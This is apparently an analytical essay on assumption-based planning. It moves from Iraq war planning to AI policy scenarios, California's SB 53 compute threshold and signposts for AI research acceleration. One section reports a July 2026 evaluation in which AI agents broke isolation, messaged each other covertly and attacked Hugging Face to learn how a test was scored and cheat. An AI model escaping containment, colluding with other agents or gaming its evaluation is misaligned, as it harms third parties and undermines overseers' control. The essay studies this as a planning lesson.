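The clearest warning came from planners at the headquarters that commanded the ground forces. In early 2003 they tested their plan in war games, with a "red team" that looked for weaknesses. By mid-February, some of them had concluded that the campaign would produce conditions "at odds with meeting the strategic objectives". They expected the invasion to break the regime's means of control, and the greatest danger to come just after the regime collapsed. They recommended planning to control the borders, deciding which sites to protect first, and providing enough resources to restore order quickly.

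They took this to their commander, Lieutenant General David McKiernan, who chose not to change the combat plan. McKiernan considered the Iraqi army the greatest immediate threat and did not have enough troops to both fight it and prepare for disorder. Given his troop numbers, his choice was defensible. After the briefing, nobody on the staff was willing to raise the matter again.

McKiernan did agree to a sequel called ECLIPSE II, a separate plan for the period after the fighting. It met the requirements of joint doctrine but added no soldiers. The planners had revised it 15 times by mid-March and issued the final draft on 12 April, three days after American troops took central Baghdad. That draft still assumed that Iraqi officials would keep local services running. The planners also worked out how many brigades they would need to maintain security, but only by spreading the forces they already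 had across the country.

Planners could have estimated the number of troops needed in Iraq from earlier operations. Peacekeeping in Bosnia and Kosovo had required about 20 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants, which for Iraq's 25 million people comes to 500,000. Franks envisaged a maximum of 250,000, or 10 per 1,000, and the number in Iraq never reached that. The 140,000 Americans there at the end of 2006 were fewer than 6 per 1,000. The comparison is rough, because the number needed depends on the terrain, the neighbours and the strength of the resistance. But it supports the estimate that General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, gave the Senate in February 2003, when he said the job would take several hundred thousand soldiers. Two days later Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, called that estimate "wildly off the mark".

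Central Command also had older warnings. Its previous war plan called for more than 380,000 troops. In 1999 General Anthony Zinni, who then led the command, organised a war game called Desert Crossing to study what might happen after Saddam fell. Battle and Blanton summarise the game as assuming 400,000 troops "and still a mess". Kniazkov (2006), in *US Military Had Different Strategy Ahead Of Iraq War*, reported that many key elements of the resulting blueprint for an occupation were never used.

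### A hedge that the commanders cancelled

The Iraq invasion plan contained one substantial hedge: troops would keep arriving after the main fighting until the coalition had achieved its final objectives. When American forces entered Baghdad, Rumsfeld and Franks stopped further deployments, including that of the 1st Cavalry Division. They did not ask the planning staffs for advice. At least one officer at the main Army headquarters in Iraq said its staff would have preferred to keep to the original plan.

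This was damaging because the warning time was shorter than the lead time for more troops. The looting began as soon as the regime fell, so the first unmistakable sign that the police had gone came after the assumption had failed. A division takes weeks to move and prepare, so the coalition could not wait for a signpost before sending for more troops. It needed them nearby before it knew whether it would use them.

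Some planners did prepare for a humanitarian emergency. An interagency team began meeting in the autumn of 2002 and wrote detailed plans for large numbers of refugees and for shortages of food, water and medicine. The emergency never came, because the war was short and left supply networks largely intact. A sensible hedge often goes unused, so this does not make the plans a mistake. They show that the government could prepare for a danger once it had agreed that the danger was real.

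RAND suggests a political reason why the Bush administration did not prepare for disorder in Iraq. Supporters of the war tended to argue that rebuilding the country would be manageable, and opponents argued that it would not be. Once Bush had decided to invade, officials who raised doubts about the aftermath may have seemed to be obstructing the decision. The quick removal of the Taliban in Afghanistan had also made an easy transition seem more likely.

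Responsibility for the aftermath was also unclear. Franks expected civilians in Washington to handle it, but the Pentagon created a civilian office for this only eight weeks before the invasion. At a planning meeting in February, officials asked who would keep order but did not settle the question. Bensahel adds in *Mission Not Accomplished* (2006) that the occupation then had too few civilian staff, so the military led much of the reconstruction.

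British inquiries reached similar conclusions. In 2005 the House of Commons Defence Committee found that American and British planning did not fully reflect the wide range of predictions people had made about post-war Iraq. In 2016 the Iraq Inquiry, led by John Chilcot, rejected the argument that the problems could be seen only in hindsight, because officials had explicitly identified the risks of internal strife and al-Qaeda activity before the invasion.

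More troops might not have prevented the insurgency, and there is no way to test this. But the case shows the limits of listing assumptions. Planners had stated several of the critical ones, and a red team had explained how the most important could fail, but the planners lacked a leader willing to commit resources to a response. RAND's researchers recommend making hedging actions "an integral part of the plan" and starting the planning of any war with the political outcome it is meant to produce. Otherwise, they argue, dividing a war into phases encourages planners to put off planning the last phase until it is too late to change the first.

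### Getting doubts to the people who decide

Steven Popper, one of the developers of robust decision making, has proposed changing how the whole American national security system makes decisions. In *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (Popper, 2022), he starts from the observation that the United States has lost few battles in over half a century but has seldom achieved the political outcomes it sought from its wars. He identifies six obstacles to better planning.

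One problem is the separation of short-term operations from long-term aims, for which Iraq is the main example. Another is what the economist Herbert Simon called *uncertainty absorption*. Junior analysts know how doubtful their evidence is, but each level of an organisation leaves out some of those doubts when it summarises the evidence for the next. Israel's leaders in 1973 likewise did not hear the doubts of analysts who disagreed with the official assessment. Popper thinks leaders should be able to examine a recommendation and see which assumptions it depends on, without being sent every raw report, which would overwhelm them.

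The third obstacle is that each agency keeps its information and responsibilities to itself. The fourth is that a planning team under pressure reads ambiguous evidence as support for its plan and resents anyone who raises doubts late. Popper would make red teams a routine part of planning from the start, so that critics do not have to challenge a team that is already satisfied with its plan.

The fifth obstacle is that scenarios, which were supposed to keep planners aware of uncertainty, became another set of fixed assumptions. The Defense Department developed an approved set of future conflicts to help it decide what forces it would need. Agreeing on the set was slow and expensive because all the services had to accept it. Once they had, nobody wanted to reopen it, especially if a new scenario might make one service's favourite programme look unnecessary.

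The last obstacle is that offices responsible for thinking about the future ask busy people difficult questions and contribute nothing obvious to current work. Organisations often create these offices with enthusiasm and later neglect them. According to Popper, the ones that survive have persuaded other parts of the organisation to ask for their work.

Popper proposes using computers less to predict the future and more to compare decisions across many possible futures. Modellers who want better predictions tend to keep adding detail. In Popper's example, a model of Ukrainian farming might separate wheat, rye and buckwheat and divide the country into climate zones. Each addition makes the model look more accurate, but fewer people can understand it, and the assumptions its builders once stated openly become harder to see.

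This would help most where doubts get lost on their way up the hierarchy and where nobody dares to change the scenarios, because a computer can test a plan against far more cases than a committee can negotiate. It would have helped less in Iraq. McKiernan heard the red team's warning directly, and Wolfowitz dismissed Shinseki's estimate in public. A better display of the same assumptions would not have given McKiernan more troops or made doubts about the aftermath more welcome. Popper accepts that overcoming all six obstacles is "a tall order".

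The war in Ukraine has since exposed another assumption that was visible mainly in budgets. In early 2022 American factories made about 14,000 standard 155-millimetre artillery shells a month, a number Ukraine could fire in a few days of heavy fighting. That rate was adequate only if a major land war was short or stocks lasted until the factories caught up. The Army set a goal of 100,000 shells a month, but three years later production had reached only about 40,000. Building factories and training workers takes years, so a country that wants to be able to expand production quickly has to pay for spare capacity before it knows whether it will need it.

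## The assumptions behind current AI strategies

People who plan for artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how fast it will improve, how easily rivals can copy it and how dangerous it will be. Several recent strategy documents therefore describe a range of futures instead of one forecast. Describing futures is only part of assumption-based planning, which also tests a particular plan and adds signposts and hedges.

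### Eight worlds

The document closest to the method is Sullivan and Feldman's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article in the magazine Foreign Affairs. Jake Sullivan was the American national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman has built AI systems for the government. They argue that every confident argument about AI policy depends on hidden assumptions, which they reduce to three questions:

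- Will progress accelerate towards *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself, or will it level off for a long time?
- Will breakthroughs be easy or hard to copy?
- Is China racing to build the most advanced systems, or does it plan to imitate them later?

With two answers to each question, there are eight possible worlds.

| World | Progress | Catching up | China | Main task for the United States |
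|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Reach the frontier first and secure it |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Manage a lead that worries other countries |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Withstand threats from widely available AI |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a short lead to build defences |
| 5 | Levels off | Hard | Racing | Fund research steadily and spread AI widely |
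| 6 | Levels off | Hard | Not racing | Consolidate a comfortable lead |
| 7 | Levels off | Easy | Racing | Get American systems adopted abroad first |
| 8 | Levels off | Easy | Not racing | Make American systems the default abroad |

Planners choose the world they think most likely as a base case and check each policy against it. Then they hedge by asking which policies work in several worlds, which they could reverse, and which would do harm if the base case is wrong. Sullivan and Feldman want intelligence agencies to watch the pace of progress, the speed at which others copy new abilities, and Chinese investment. They also recognise that policy can affect what the agencies observe, since limits on chip exports make it harder for others to catch up.

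The article therefore covers assumptions, signposts, shaping and hedging, but in general terms. The hedges matter because the base case will probably be wrong. If three answers are independent and each is 70 percent likely to be right, the chance that all three are right is only 34 percent. These answers aren't independent, because Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing "overnight" if the United States reaches superintelligence, which could quickly turn World 2 into World 1.

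The article's signposts are too vague to serve as triggers because they have no thresholds or dates. The article also recommends that the government keep a plan ready for each of the eight worlds, although Dewar and colleagues found more than six unwieldy.

A planner also needs more precise assumptions than the three questions provide. For example, the limits on selling advanced chips to China are most valuable when it is hard for China to catch up. When catching up is easy, Sullivan and Feldman write, the value of the limits depends on why it is easy. If China has developed its own alternative to American computing hardware, the limits are nearly useless. If Chinese companies are stealing American models, or training cheaper ones to imitate them (distillation), the limits can still buy time. Someone who defends the policy should therefore watch for Chinese hardware that can train leading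 models, not just for signs that China is catching up.

### Futures without a plan

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British officials a broader set of futures. Its five scenarios combine six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how secure it is, how widely people use it, how many jobs it displaces, and how far countries cooperate. In the mildest scenario, "Slow Burn", progress slows and AI causes less disruption than expected. In the most extreme, "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and poses severe risks because it does not act as its developers intend.

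The office had built an earlier set in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. Five uncertainties with two extremes each gave 32 combinations. The team removed the implausible ones, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The new set keeps this method but adds a sixth uncertainty.

The scenarios leave out likelihoods and any action by the British government so that any government department can test its own policy against them. The office suggests using them for contingency planning and early warning, but a department first has to work out its own load-bearing assumptions. It also has to look for assumptions that all five scenarios share. For example, every scenario includes barriers that make adoption uneven, so a policy could pass all five tests without being tested against a future in which organisations adopt AI quickly and evenly.

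The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, states more of its assumptions. *The future of AI* (2025) sets out five scenarios based mainly on whether AI research speeds itself up and whether one organisation or several control the most advanced systems. Each scenario begins with a list of assumptions and has two endings. In "Plateau", developers run out of good training data, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) struggle with long tasks, businesses adopt AI slowly, and investors lose interest.

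The scenario can happen only if these assumptions hold, but listing them does not show which plans depend on them. A European government counting on having time to catch up would have to notice for itself that it was relying on Plateau.

The centre's dated events can serve as rough signposts. In Plateau, progress has flattened further by late 2026. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a GovAI report first published by the Carnegie Endowment, instead describes striking advances over the previous year in fields from mathematics to coding. A plan that depended on progress levelling off by 2026 has already failed, though progress could still level off later.

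In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2025), Michael Mazarr and Anca Agachi of RAND compare strategies instead of futures. They survey existing strategy documents, set out six archetypal strategies, and finish with several "no-regret steps" that could begin a national strategy. They expect AI to change the balance of power between countries, though perhaps more slowly than enthusiasts claim.

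A no-regret step is useful when people cannot agree on an assumption, because it is worth taking either way. It needs no signpost and isn't a hedge against any particular failure. Sullivan and Feldman name several priorities that matter in most of their worlds, including computing power, energy and alliances. But "no regret" usually means only that the benefits exceed the costs. Suppose a government can spend 5 on electricity supply, which brings benefits of 8 if AI advances quickly and 6 if it advances slowly. It could instead spend the 5 on security, which would bring 12 if AI advances quickly and 2 if it advances slowly. The electricity pays for itself in both futures, but if AI advances quickly, the government would regret choosing it, because security would have brought 4 more. No-regret steps also don't settle the contested choices.

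RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* argues that nobody can know how AI will develop, so American leaders should be ready to adapt their plans whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about the technology. Despite the paper's title, this is closer to Dewar's argument than to planning for a single worst case.

### A law that counts calculations

Assumptions are easier to find in a law than in a strategy, because a law's wording commits the government to a choice. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. According to the National Law Review, it defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model) trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". These operations are elementary calculations, such as multiplying two numbers, and their total is the model's *training compute*.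 A company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. The strictest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The law is meant to prevent catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Its reasoning can be written as a "therefore" statement: a model capable of causing such harm takes more than 10^26 operations to train, therefore the state need only supervise companies that train models above that threshold.

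Compute has advantages as a dividing line. A developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas people may argue for months about what a finished model can do. A compute threshold also spares small companies. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law on these grounds, provided the state keeps the definition of "frontier" up to date.

The negation test shows that this assumption is load-bearing. Suppose a company trains a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, half the limit. If the company has never trained a model above the limit, the law's duties for frontier developers do not apply to it. If it has, it is still a frontier developer, but it can release the smaller model without the safety report that the law requires for a new frontier model.

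California's lawmakers knew the assumption could fail, but expected it to hold for the time being. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that the act mentions possible future risks from smaller systems and the need for further legislation.

### What could break the assumption

The most obvious threat is better training methods, which produce the same ability with fewer operations. Distillation is another, because a developer can use a large model to train a smaller one. A small specialised model could also be dangerous in one field, such as biology, without being near the frontier in general.

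If better methods make training *k* times as efficient each year, a capability that takes *C* operations to train today will take only 10^26, the legal limit, after ln(*C*/10^26)/ln *k* years.

| Operations needed today | Efficiency doubles each year | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency rises sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26 | 1.6 years | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |
| 10^27 | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
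| 10^28 | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |

A fixed limit therefore covers less each year. If efficiency triples each year, a capability that needs ten times the limit today will need less than the limit in about two years.

Strong evidence that this was already happening came on 4 December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan disclosed that most of the company's Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 operations. A participant in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes the article as adding that many had used "considerably less". The participant also reports Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training,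 which SB 53 also counts.

Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, points out that the statement covers most models but not all. According to Anthropic, some of the models below the limit had advanced the frontier, but its strongest, such as Claude Fable, may well have exceeded it. Nesov also roughly calculates that if the first version of Fable 5, a recent frontier model, needed 3 × 10^26 operations and new methods have since tripled efficiency, a developer could now match it with 10^26, exactly the limit. Both inputs are Nesov's guesses.

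Kaplan's figure is direct evidence against the assumption that frontier models use more than 10^26 operations. It is weaker evidence against the assumption that only models using that many operations could cause a catastrophe, because nobody has shown that one of the smaller Claude models could cause one. But the law uses frontier status as a proxy for danger, and the evidence now suggests that its definition excludes many frontier models.

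Almost everyone had expected larger training runs. In Plateau, the Centre for Future Generations' scenario in which AI disappoints, the largest public models still use well over 10^27 operations by mid-2026. In one of its endings, governments respond to a wave of cyberattacks by banning the open publication of models above 10^26. By Kaplan's figures, that ban would still have allowed a company to publish most of the year's Claude models.

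### California's fallback

SB 53 includes a way to correct its definitions. Business and Professions Code section 22757.14 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend updates that keep "frontier model" applying to models at the frontier of AI development, taking into account changes in technology and the thresholds used in federal and international rules. California Agency Reports, a register of reports that state agencies must submit, lists the first report as due by 1 January 2027, with another due each year after that.

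This is a scheduled review, not a trigger, because nothing changes automatically when the definition stops working. An earlier version of the bill would have let the state's attorney general change which developers it covered by regulation. Lawmakers replaced this power with the department's annual recommendations, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The legislature now has to pass a new law for each change, which gives elected politicians control over whom the state regulates but takes longer.

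Suppose the department recommends a lower limit on 1 January 2027. Most new California laws take effect on the 1 January after they pass, so the change would normally begin in 2028. If efficiency triples during 2027, a limit that was right when the department chose it will be three times too high when it takes effect. Lawmakers could allow for this by choosing a lower number or by writing in an annual reduction.

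Lawyers at first read the review as protection against the opposite problem, a law that covers too many developers. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explained that more models could cross the threshold as computing became cheaper. This could still happen among companies that train large models inefficiently. The state would then be supervising those companies while missing efficient developers with better models.

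The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, is more flexible. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's limit. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities warrant it. This lets the Commission act on evidence about a particular model without new legislation, but developers are less sure beforehand which rules will apply to them.

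California's definition affects how much the state can learn. *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as a response to an evidence dilemma, in which governments that act too early may lock in bad policies and those that wait may leave people exposed. The law requires companies to disclose how they manage risks so that later rules can draw on the evidence. In assumption-based planning, this resembles improving the signposts. If efficient models fall outside the definition, the state will lose mandatory evidence about the models that prove its assumption wrong and will have to rely on what companies publish voluntarily.

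Politicians have shown interest in changing the law. On 18 November 2026 the Governor of California announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight". AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI, so either a mistake in the definition or a correction to it could spread.

### Danger before release

Many safety rules apply when a company releases a model. SB 53, for example, requires a transparency report at or before release. The implicit assumption is that a model does little harm while it remains inside the company. This assumption would fail if thieves stole the model, employees misused it, or the model caused harm during a test.

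The last of these happened in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched tens of thousands of agents in an evaluation of their hacking skills. The agents ran on several models, at least one of them internal. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, concluded that the attack's main purpose was to learn how the test was scored. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat.

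METR's counts are approximate because it had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable". The central fact, that models OpenAI was testing hacked their way out, does not depend on those counts. OpenAI's own investigation also found this, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

The unauthorised messages were a usable signpost. They began on the evening of 8 July, more than two days before the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. Pausing an evaluation should take far less time than that, but the warning was useful only if somebody was watching for communication between isolated agents and had the authority to stop the test.

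A defender of release-based rules could reply that this was a failure of containment, and that companies test models before release to discover such behaviour. Pre-release testing would then have its own load-bearing assumption, that the test is contained. A government that demands more tests of dangerous skills without also demanding secure places to run them could cause more incidents of this kind.

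SB 53 partly addresses this. Large frontier developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their frontier models internally, and must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments. These duties again apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a company tests an efficient model below that threshold, both assumptions fail, and the state may receive no assessment before or after the release.

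The incident also counts against part of Sullivan and Feldman's framework. In World 5, where progress levels off, they expect risk management to focus less on loss of control and more on people misusing AI. The agents of July 2026 were well short of superintelligence, and hundreds of them attacked a company without being told to. A planner confident that progress would soon level off would still have to prepare for such attacks.

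### One detailed scenario or many

Some strategists think planners learn more from one detailed future than from a set of outlines. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its month-by-month scenario *AI 2027*, makes this case in *Scenario scrutiny for AI policy*. Writing out how a policy would unfold step by step means deciding who does what and when, which exposes steps that a general proposal leaves hidden. For example, a minister can promise to "monitor AI development" without saying what inspectors would measure, but someone writing a scenario in which inspectors arrive at a data centre has to decide what they measure there.

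The group also has a proposal for an international agreement, called Plan A. As backslashN describes it, Plan A would make advances in training methods public, because governments would be monitoring every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. Kaplan's disclosure happened to call this assumption into question. Within a day of Kaplan's article, readers on LessWrong had noticed that if training a frontier model takes less compute than the plan assumed, smaller clusters that nobody monitors become dangerous sooner. One reader concluded that covert projects would be easier and that the pause in the plan could not last as long.

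Because the plan is specific, critics can quantify the problem. Suppose an unmonitored cluster can perform 10^25 operations a month. It needs 30 months to train a model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations, but only 10 months if better methods reduce the requirement to 10^26. Nesov replied that the damage depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need, so the people disagreeing at least know which number they have to estimate. The news would not have counted against a proposal that merely called for cooperation on compute, because that proposal would have been too vague to test.

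In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project make a more limited proposal that avoids this assumption. Companies would disclose how they divide their computing power, and an independent auditor would check. They would then move much of it from improving AI to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping the share used to improve AI at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Because the cap applies to a company's total effort, the proposal doesn't depend on whether any one model exceeds 10^26 operations. It does assume that research slows when researchers have less compute, and this is now the assumption to test.

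Sullivan and Feldman give the usual reply, that betting everything on a single story is "tempting but dangerous". Adding detail makes a story more convincing but less likely, because every added step must also come true. A sequence of twenty steps, each with a 90 percent chance of following from the one before, has only a 12 percent chance of happening in full. A planner who has spent weeks on such a story may forget this and may start to see every piece of news as a sign that the story is coming true. Using one story also means testing a plan only against the dangers in that story. In RAND's study of growth and pollution, even testing against three stories did not reveal the weakness of the plan called Slight Speed-Up.

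Much of this dispute disappears once planners distinguish between testing a plan against a scenario and predicting that the scenario will happen. An engineer can learn from dropping a phone onto concrete without predicting that its owner will drop it in exactly that way. Likewise, the weakness in Plan A would matter in any future where training becomes much more efficient, even if the rest of the scenario that exposed it never happened. The objection is much stronger against a government that commits its budget to one scenario, because the money is wasted if the scenario is wrong.

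Planners can therefore begin with one detailed scenario, note each point where the plan needed something to go right, and then change those points one at a time. The two endings of Plateau nearly follow this method. They share the same events up to 2027, when a leading company stakes its future on an enormous training run. In one ending, the run brings only modest gains, and AI settles into everyday use. In the other, the run succeeds, a rival matches the result within four months and releases a version that anyone can download, and hackers strip out the safeguards. A policy that works in the first ending and fails in the second depends on the result of that run.

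## Signposts for AI progress

Many plans for AI assume that AI will not sharply speed up AI research within the planning horizon. This assumption is load-bearing for California's yearly review of its definition of a frontier model, because the definition would fall far behind if several years of progress happened in one year.

Before choosing signposts, planners have to decide how large a speed-up in AI progress counts as sharp. Anthropic sets a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it will manage the risks of its models. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold has two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to improve at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Second, the automation of research must be a plausible cause, as opposed to growth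 in computing power or other inputs.

### The length of task AI can finish

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's *time horizon*. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives each task to an AI agent six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time humans need. The 50 percent time horizon is the human completion time at which the predicted chance of success is 50 percent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the time horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent can work alone.

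In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is faster than most people expected. In January, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance of more than about 40 hours. By March, Cotra already thought this forecast was much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

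However, a horizon that doubles at a constant rate shows rapid progress but no acceleration. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the earlier doubling time as four months, or 3 doublings a year. A doubling time of 3.6 months means 3.3 doublings a year, which is only 1.1 times as fast. But that is at least 1.7 times as fast as the average for 2019 to 2025, which Cotra puts at slightly under two doublings a year. The same measurement can therefore suggest almost no speed-up or a large one, so planners have to set the baseline as well as the threshold.

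The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a plausible systematic error in those times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Some doublings are also harder to achieve than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

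### Research work inside the companies

METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the answers, whereas real research depends on knowing a project's history. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, measured how the company's agents perform on tasks its researchers give them. It estimated that in October the agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 percent in March. The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

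If agents succeed at about half the tasks of this length, their time horizon on real research work is around three hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them at an 80 percent success rate and finds that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. This gap is a strong argument against assuming that AI can replace a researcher for a week, but it is weaker evidence that research isn't speeding up, because OpenAI's share doubled in seven months.

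The share also depends on what researchers choose to delegate. It understates the improvement if they give the agents harder work as they come to trust them, and overstates the improvement if they learn to avoid hopeless requests. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration* (2026), used an AI classifier to judge success and left out uncertain outcomes. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a person to intervene.

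OpenAI expects the work that is hardest to automate to become the bottleneck. Suppose coding and monitoring take up 60 percent of a project and AI makes them ten times as fast. The project then takes 46 percent as long, which makes it about 2.2 times as fast. Even if AI did this work instantly, the project would be only 2.5 times as fast. A larger speed-up requires AI to take over some of the judgement, such as deciding which experiments to run.

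AI still does poorly on some work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met its standard for an employee. One explanation is that developers can most easily train models on work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, and a computer cannot check whether a new evaluation is useful.

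### The pace of improvement

Only a few organisations have tried to measure the speed-up directly. METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the public index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164.

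Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

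In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user suggests a milder reading of the data, in which scores jumped once, with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, and then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. A single jump would be weaker evidence about future progress than a lasting change of pace, but dprkay accepts that a jump alone does not fit the data.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's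 leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported.

These statements may be compatible, since AI can contribute a great deal to progress even if progress is no faster than before, for instance if other sources of improvement are shrinking. A planner should give the October report more weight because it relied on a measurement and the interview gave no figure. But the interview is a good reason to ask DeepMind for the latest value of its index.

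### Weighing the signs and setting a threshold

| Signpost | Latest value | Speed compared with earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Doubles every 3.6 months | 1.1 times, or at least 1.7 times the 2019–2025 rate |
| Anthropic's capability index | Two years of past progress in one | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, all developers | Rising faster than before | 1.4 times |
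| DeepMind's internal index | Rising steadily | About the same |
| OpenAI's unaided research tasks | 46 percent, up from 23 | Cannot be calculated |
| METR's test of designing evaluations | No AI design judged useful | Cannot be calculated |

No signpost here suggests that progress is slowing, but the strongest evidence of acceleration comes from one company, and a planner should count it only once. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, and AP (2026) reported the doubled pace as news, but neither had a separate source. OpenAI's figures are more independent. They show AI doing more of the work, which makes a speed-up more likely, but they don't measure it. METR's test of designing evaluations counts against a large speed-up, because it suggests that research still has to wait for human judgement.

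The right threshold depends on the plan. Suppose a government needs three years to prepare for systems that would arrive in six years at the old pace. If the pace doubles, the systems will arrive in three years, so a government that waits for proof of the doubling before it starts will be too late. If it needs a year to confirm a speed-up, it needs four years in all and can tolerate at most 6/4, or 1.5 times, the old pace. For this plan, 1.5 is a better threshold than Anthropic's 2.

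The government could then respond in two stages. It would begin cheap preparations when an outside assessor finds that the lower end of the confidence interval has reached 1.5 at any leading company, since one company is enough to make the plan fail. It would make expensive commitments when a second company reaches that level or the estimate for all developers reaches 1.5, because one company's index is a weak basis for spending a great deal. As of November 2026, the first trigger has just been reached and the second has not, though the estimate for all developers is close, at 1.4.

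This calculation assumes that the speed-up stays constant. Cotra argues that if each improvement in AI makes the next one come faster, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. No signpost could then give three years' warning, so the government would have to start preparing without one.

### Clear, hard to fake and independently watched

These measures do poorly on clarity, one of the standards Dewar and colleagues set for signposts. In August 2026 Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the company's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Two informed readers could therefore disagree, given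 the same evidence, about whether the signpost had appeared.

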